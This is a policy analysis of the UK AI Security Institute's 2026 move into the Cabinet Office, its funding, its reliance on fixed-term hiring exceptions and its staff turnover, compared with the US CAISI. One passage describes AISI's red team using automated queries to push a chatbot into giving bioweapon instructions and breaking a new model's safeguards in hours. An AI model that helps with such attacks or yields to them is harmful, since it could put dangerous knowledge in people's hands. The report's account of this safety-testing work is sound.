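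The government again named the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, but this time it appointed a scientist, Patrick Vallance, as chair. Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, reports directly to the Prime Minister. The AI Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, as the official in charge.

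The July announcements did not say whom AISI would report to. This could become a problem because the taskforce wants departments to use more AI, while AISI looks for reasons to be careful with it. If they disagree about a model that the government wants to buy, Vallance has a guaranteed route to Burnham, but AISI's directors may not. Some personal links reduce the risk. Ilott knows AISI well, and Jade Leung, its vice-chair, also advises the taskforce on security.

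Ministers share responsibility for AI. Narayan attends Cabinet and works for both the Prime Minister's office and the business department, which still handles AI investment and infrastructure. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) thought it unclear how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

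That July, the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI, which did not reply until September and then offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that Parliament did not expect public institutions to work this way. Byrne did not blame the reorganisation, and AISI may just have been busy. The dispute does not seem to have done lasting harm, since the committee called in November for the government to strengthen AISI.

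Opinions differ on whether the centre of government is a good place for a technical unit. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments even from the Cabinet Office. Ball thinks the service owed its early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments. Both can be right about different periods. A unit's location matters more for the AI Taskforce, which has to persuade departments to change how they work, than for AISI, which mainly needs companies to let it test their models.

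### Whether the move is complete

The Cabinet Office has clearly taken over political responsibility for AISI. It announced Leung's new role in September, and Burnham took the directors' letter to Parliament in November. The administrative side of the move is much harder to follow.

In August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked three departments where DSIT's work was going (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). The answer came in September. More than seven weeks after the break-up, the government had still not settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions would go (MLex, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*, 2026). It expected to do so by the end of the month. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that some staff did not yet know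 where they would work.

The letter confirmed that AISI would go to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but it left "corporate functions" unsettled, a term that usually means personnel, finance and IT. AISI relied on DSIT's officials to make its case to the Civil Service Commission and process its contracts, so it could move and still be waiting for the staff who do this work.

The AI Security Institute's website still placed it in DSIT in October. The page with its 30 November letter to Burnham did too, and also carried DSIT's logo and a link to DSIT's website. This is weak evidence that the move is unfinished, because the footer may just be out of date. Still, an institute that had fully joined the Prime Minister's office might be expected to mention it after four months.

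Very little is public about the arrangements that matter most to AISI's staff:

- **Contracts.** A minister can make an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 to transfer a department's property, rights and liabilities. AISI would need its agreements for computing and access to models to carry on under the Cabinet Office, but the government does not seem to have said how it arranged this.
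- **Pay.** Civil servants normally keep their existing terms when their team changes department. The July vacancy that gave AISI's latest pay levels closed on the 19th, before the break-up, so it does not show what the Cabinet Office offers new recruits.
- **The exception allowance.** Neither the Commission nor the government appears to have announced whether the Cabinet Office took over DSIT's class approval. The Commission's next half-yearly lists should show which department is making AISI's appointments.
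- **Budget.** Parliament votes money to departments, and the government usually records transfers between them in revised estimates early in the following year. The formal record of AISI's move may therefore not appear until 2027.

Pay could cause problems later even if nothing changed in July. Dunlop includes aligning civil servants' salaries among the costs of a reorganisation, which can total hundreds of millions of pounds. The Cabinet Office could keep AISI's technical allowance as it is, since DSIT already treated it as a special case. But the Cabinet Office now has two AI teams in the same building, and if the taskforce hires engineers, they will probably ask for the same pay.

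AISI's overall budget looks healthier than this suggests. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, but spread over three years it would raise AISI's £66 million a year by about 60%. The £120 million is presumably part of the £500 million for AI and cyber security that the Prime Minister's Office described in November.

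The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models. AISI also studies biological risks, so it may compete with the lab for the same scientists. The lab will be able to offer them extensive free use of models from companies that AISI tests.

### The American institute after Biden

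Staying at NIST has protected CAISI's direct-hire authority, but almost everything else about the center has changed since the Biden administration announced it in November 2023.

Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised the White House on economic policy, became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. That August, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. It was always much smaller than the UK's AISI, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. NIST does not seem to publish how many people work at the institute.

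Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office and around the time agencies were dismissing probationary staff. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "Safety" from the institute's name, complaining that others had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". He gave the renamed centre the national security tasks of testing American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, checking foreign ones for hidden weaknesses and propaganda, and resisting foreign regulation that might burden American companies.

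Kelly's staff would have been familiar with the first of these tasks. The checks on foreign models gave CAISI a new political use, and that September it reported in an evaluation that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Opposing other countries' regulation is a more unusual job for a testing laboratory, and it gives the staff a reason to want particular results when they help to set international standards.

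CAISI's problems became more obvious in 2026, when it lost another director, stopped hiring and publishing, and got its second new name.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Host | DSIT, then the Cabinet Office from July 2026 | NIST throughout |
| Work added by new leaders | Criminal misuse, international standards | Foreign models, opposing foreign regulation |
| Work dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | "Safety" as a stated aim |
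| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors and a vice-chair | No permanent director |
| Publication in November 2026 | Continuing | Stopped |
| Known funding | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million set aside in 2024 |

### People, tests and mission

AISI has kept more of its people than its changes of name and host might suggest. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI before the 2024 election, and in November 2026 he was one of the two directors who wrote to Burnham. Ilott left AISI for a bigger job in AI policy, so the government kept his experience. Leung stopped running the technical work but did not leave altogether. These people are all senior, so their examples are little evidence of whether the engineers stayed.

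The testing has also continued, apart from the weeks in September 2026 when American companies withheld new models. AISI now compares models over time, and found that two leading models with publicly downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It could compare the two periods only because it had run similar tests under Starmer's government.

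AISI's mission has changed less than its name. It started with a broad interest in what advanced AI could do, and has since dropped one subject and added a few others. The Straits Times reported that AISI's directors told Burnham in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", a view the institute could also have expressed in 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

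By contrast, CAISI's written mission still includes testing for serious risks, but it has lost leaders and stopped publishing. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to let the US government test new models before AISI did. At least some officials clearly wanted the tests, but it is not clear whether CAISI was running them or the government had given the work to another team.

### Protection or exposure

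The hopeful reading of these changes is that working on security and being close to the head of government protect an AI institute. Conservative and Labour ministers can both support work that prevents cyber attacks, and so can an American president who dislikes regulation. A prime minister who chairs the new Cabinet committee on AI will want expert advice nearby. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, has praised AISI in Parliament and, according to Byrne's transcript, credited Sunak, a Conservative, with establishing it, so he is unlikely to abolish it soon.

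AISI's new funding fits this reading, but the move may not have caused it. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become an important issue since July. AI companies were using their models to build the next ones, and AI-assisted cyber attacks were increasing. Any prime minister might have spent more on testing that autumn, wherever AISI was. AISI also had good access while it was still in DSIT, because Leung was already the Prime Minister's adviser.

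A security mission helped CAISI even less. It may have helped the institute survive the first months of Trump's second term, when the administration was closing other technical teams, but it did not keep a director in post for long or keep hiring open. CAISI adopted much the same mission as AISI, so the mission alone cannot explain why AISI is growing.

A more pessimistic interpretation is that both institutes survived by giving up part of their work, and that a change of leader will do more harm to a unit close to the leader. The US Digital Service is an example, because its place in the White House made it useful to a president with very different plans.

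The first part of this is more convincing for CAISI than for AISI. AISI gave up its work on bias, but it still investigates loss of control and warns the Prime Minister about it in public. CAISI has to oppose regulation abroad and now publishes nothing, so if it finds something alarming about an American model, the public may not hear about it.

The second part is harder to judge because AISI has been at the centre of government for only a few months, under the Prime Minister who moved it there. AISI would not have been safe in an ordinary department either. DSIT looked stable in early July 2026, but Burnham abolished it in his first week. In the US, political appointees redirected CAISI even though it sits within NIST, an agency that is more than a century old and organisationally distant from the White House.

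The most important factor seems to be whether the current leader wants the institute's work and trusts that particular team to do it. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all wanted AISI's work, for somewhat different reasons. A team close to the leader feels the effects of that support sooner, both good and bad. When Burnham requested new international standards, for example, he gave AISI only about two weeks.

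A future prime minister who thought AISI's warnings were hurting investment could act just as quickly. The business department already handles AI growth, and a single written statement would be enough to transfer AISI there.

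## Growth, fixed terms and staff turnover

Even under a supportive prime minister, AISI has to keep replacing staff because it appoints many specialists for only two years. As it grows, it has to find more people each year.

### AISI's staff numbers since 2023

AISI does not seem to publish a regular staff count. Its progress reports and its host department's accounts give occasional figures, but these figures measure different things.

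| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in DSIT |
| October 2023 | 150 years | Combined experience in frontier AI |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers |
| July 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff |

In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its research team had tripled, but did not give its size. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, described the team's combined years of experience as the institute's "core KPI" (its main performance measure). The total was 168 years, or about seven for each of its 23 researchers. Hogarth wanted a team of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) put it at over 30 in May. Ilott and Leung gave no number in *Our First Year* in November 2024, so it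 is unclear whether the institute met the target.

DSIT (2026) gave a figure for "technical staff" in its last annual report, whereas earlier figures were for "technical researchers". The newer term may include engineers who build the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) systems but do no research. If the two terms mean roughly the same thing, AISI gained about three technical people a month, after departures, between May 2024 and early 2026. In January 2026, AISI's blog page still gave an old figure of "over 30" technical staff.

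There seems to be no official figure for AISI's total staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported "roughly 100 employees", but that is probably the number of technical staff alone, since AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on AISI's strategy for two years, saw it grow "from dozens to hundreds of staff", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. That would mean at least 200 people, though the phrase comes from a press release and may be imprecise.

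### Why exceptions are harder to keep at scale

A unit that hires 20 people who can break through an AI model's safeguards can explain to a regulator why it needs each of them. A unit of 300 also needs managers, recruiters and people to run its computers. The AI Security Institute, for example, has advertised for a workplace technology engineer in its talent and operations directorate. Most large employers have someone like that, so it would be hard to argue that the job needs skills found nowhere else in government.

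Monitoring also takes more work. Half the people on two-year terms leave each year, so a unit with 300 such staff has to appoint about 150 people a year. That is about a third as many as the requests for exceptions that the Civil Service Commission considered from the whole civil service in 2024-25. Even under a class approval, the Commission would have to check that the unit kept to the conditions.

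An engineer in the middle of AISI's pay range costs about £128,000 a year: £110,000 in salary and allowance, plus the employer's pension contribution. A hundred of them would cost £12.8 million, about a fifth of AISI's £66 million annual funding, and three hundred would cost £38.4 million, more than half. Neither total includes payroll taxes or support staff. AISI's extra £120 million from the Treasury could pay for some of this growth, but ministers would have more reason to ask whether every engineer needed the allowance.

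A large unit's needs are also more predictable. If AISI knows in January that it will need 20 engineers by December, its host department could run one open competition for all of them. AISI could reply that the best candidates would still take other jobs while waiting for the result.

The Civil Service Commission considers exceptions "by definition" exceptional. When it proposed the exception for highly specialist skills, it expected departments to use it infrequently, Civil Service World reported. Heavy use can also lead to legal challenges. During the pandemic, campaigners went to the High Court over the appointments of Dido Harding and Mike Coupe to senior jobs in Covid-19 testing, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service watchdog reports 600% increase in ‘exceptional’ appointments*.

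AISI has a good argument for keeping its hiring exception for researchers as it grows. Owen distinguishes exceptions that fill a short-term gap, such as hiring statisticians for a census, from those in fields where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit", and gives AI as an example of the second kind. That shortage could last for years, however many researchers AISI employs. The argument is weaker for the ordinary software and IT staff that a bigger institute also needs.

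### A worked example

If A people a year join a unit by exception and stay for T years on average, this route sustains A × T staff once the unit reaches a steady size. In an invented example, if 50 people join each year and stay for an average of two years, the route sustains 100 staff.

Now suppose 40% of the recruits get permanent posts and stay three more years. The average stay rises to 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 years, so the same 50 recruits a year maintain a staff of 160. Annual turnover falls from 50% to about 31%.

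| Change | Staff if nobody becomes permanent | Staff if some become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 160 |
| A falls from 50 to 30 a year | 60 | 96 |
| T falls from two years to 18 months | 75 | 135 |
| Share winning permanent posts falls from 40% to 20% | 100 | 130 |

Cutting recruitment reduces staff numbers the most here. But halving the share of people who become permanent would leave the unit with 30 fewer staff, a bigger loss than from shortening every fixed term by six months. Permanent posts also make growth easier, because a unit of 300 would need about 94 recruits a year instead of 150.

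Permanent posts also give the unit more time to find another way to recruit if the exceptions end. Suppose it hires nobody else after that. Without permanent posts, its staff would fall from 100 to 50 after a year and to none after two, while with them it would fall from 160 to 110 and then to 60.

AISI does not appear to publish the figures needed to do this calculation properly. It also brings in people through secondments, consulting contracts and some open competition, so losing its exceptions would not stop all recruitment.

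### How fixed-term staff can stay

An AISI researcher on a fixed term usually has to win an open competition to become permanent. Two years of similar work should be a big advantage, but a stronger outsider could still win.

The Commission can instead agree to a longer exception, which lets the person stay but only as a temporary employee. Spending a year in industry and returning does not solve the problem either, because the exception for former civil servants excludes researchers whom AISI first hired without a competition.

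Employment law limits how long a department can extend fixed-term contracts. Under regulations made in 2002, someone who has worked on successive fixed-term contracts for four years normally becomes a permanent employee, unless the employer can justify another fixed term. The employer must also tell fixed-term staff about permanent vacancies. A department that repeatedly extended AISI's contracts could end up with permanent staff who had never won a recruitment competition, so it has good reason to hold one before the four years are up.

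The 15 AISI appointments on the Commission's list for mid-2025 all had 24-month terms, which end during 2027. Any two-year terms that DSIT gave by exception in July or August 2024 ended in summer 2026, as the government was breaking up the department. The number of those appointees who stayed is not public.

### What a unit loses and gains

Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, leads one of AISI's red teams, which simulate attacks on AI systems. The New York Times watched the team use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

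AISI keeps much of its research private because publishing it could help attackers. If a researcher on this work left, colleagues would still have the code but might not know which approaches the researcher had tried and abandoned. A replacement might also have to wait for security clearance.

Relationships with companies are harder to hand over. Davies's team tells the developer about the weaknesses it finds, and the developer tries to fix them and reports back. Formal agreements cover some of this exchange, but a company's engineers may speak more freely about an unfixed flaw to someone they have worked with before.

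Training other officials preserves a little of the knowledge. Someone at AISI helped develop a course that has reached over 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The course teaches the basics of what frontier AI can do, which is useful for policy work but would not prepare anyone to replace Davies.

Turnover also brings in people who know how companies work now. In May 2024 AISI expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to be the next big subject. Two years later it was testing whether models could complete a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A researcher who left industry in 2023 would have had to learn much of this at AISI.

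Recent industry experience is especially valuable because companies do not tell AISI how they train their leading models. Pawan Mudigonda, one of AISI's research directors, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to design algorithms. Recruits like him must still keep their former employers' information confidential, but they can bring general knowledge of how such research works. AISI probably loses most when it replaces the people who run its secret tests and deal with developers. It can replace other staff more often and may even benefit from doing so.

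### AISI's leaders since 2023

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Since June 2023 |
| Vice-chair | Jade Leung | Since September 2026 |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | 2023 to autumn 2025 |
| Director (interim) | Adam Beaumont | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | Since August 2026 |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | May 2024 to September 2026 |
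| Chief strategy officer | Nate Burnikell | Since August 2026 |

Ilott had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office before becoming the taskforce's director, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer expected his appointment to strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and AISI named de Zoete director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

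AISI has promoted people who already knew the organisation. De Zoete helped set it up, and Burnikell was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led AISI's research teams, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. Hogarth has been chair throughout.

The technical leadership has changed more. Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was chief technology officer for more than two years. According to the Cabinet Office, Leung then gave up full-time work at the AI Security Institute to be vice-chair alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In November 2026 the institute listed no new chief technology officer, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had also left. De Zoete is a technology investor and Burnikell a career official, so much of the senior technical work presumably falls to the two research directors, Mudigonda and Chris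 Summerfield, who also runs a laboratory at Oxford.

### Where people go

Irving left to start Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to ensure that AI systems more capable than humans behave as intended. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, and more of the team's researchers joined them. AISI therefore lost part of a team at once, including people who had run a £30 million research programme.

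Much of the work can continue outside government, since Resolution plans to publish openly by default. But its founders acknowledge that companies may not share their most advanced models with an independent organisation unless it invests heavily in security. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They also acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own hiring may worsen the shortage, which would hurt AISI.

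Several people left much earlier. David Krueger spent six months helping to set up the taskforce and then returned to academic work. AISI announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to find other ways to work together, partly because she had other projects. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was DSIT's only AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)).

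Others have used their experience elsewhere in government. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce. Konstantin Sietzy has run AISI's talent and operations, built the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, and led one of AISI's research units, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*. Goebelbecker left government to lead a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

These examples are weak evidence of how many people join AI companies, because a nonprofit announces its new chief executive, while an engineer who moves to OpenAI may only update an online profile.

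### Rules on moves to AI companies

Britain's Business Appointment Rules apply to civil servants for up to two years after they leave. More junior staff need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the employer or seen sensitive commercial information about its competitors. An AISI engineer who had tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic could easily meet both conditions for a job at either company.

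The host department handles most applications, but since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has handled those from the most senior officials. A former official may have to wait before starting a new job, stay away from certain work, or avoid lobbying the government.

A strict waiting period could put people off joining AISI, particularly if they planned to stay only two years. Without one, a developer could hire someone who knew how AISI would test its next model. A tester who hoped to work for that developer might also hesitate to write a damaging report about it. Officials must keep government information confidential after they leave, but AISI would find it hard to tell whether a former engineer was using it to prepare a model for AISI's tests.

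American law puts fewer limits on where former officials can work. A CAISI researcher can usually join an AI company immediately. But if former officials worked personally and substantially on a specific matter, such as a contract, federal criminal law permanently bars them from trying to influence the government on that matter on the company's behalf. Officials still in government must also stay out of matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with.

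### Evidence on retention

AISI does not seem to publish how many staff leave each year. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* listed Ilott, Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Yarin Gal as leaders. By November 2026 only Summerfield had the same job. That is high turnover for 20 months, but five people are too few to show turnover among more than 100 technical staff, and Leung and Ilott still worked on AI for the government.

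Vacancies are not much more informative. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight listings, four of which only invited people to express interest. The low number could mean that few people were leaving, or that AISI was waiting for its new funding or for the reorganisation to settle before hiring. All eight listings were in London, although AISI had announced a San Francisco office in May 2024 to reach more recruits.

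Short stays are partly intentional. Some staff told The New York Times that their time at AISI was a government "tour of duty", and many had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. If a researcher leaves after two years as planned, AISI has not failed to retain them. It would be more worrying if people left after six months, or if those who wanted to stay could not get permanent posts.

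AISI could publish anonymous figures on how long its staff stay, how many fixed-term staff win permanent posts and what kinds of employer leavers join. It already has to report to the Commission each person it appoints under its class approval, so recording when those people leave would take little extra work.
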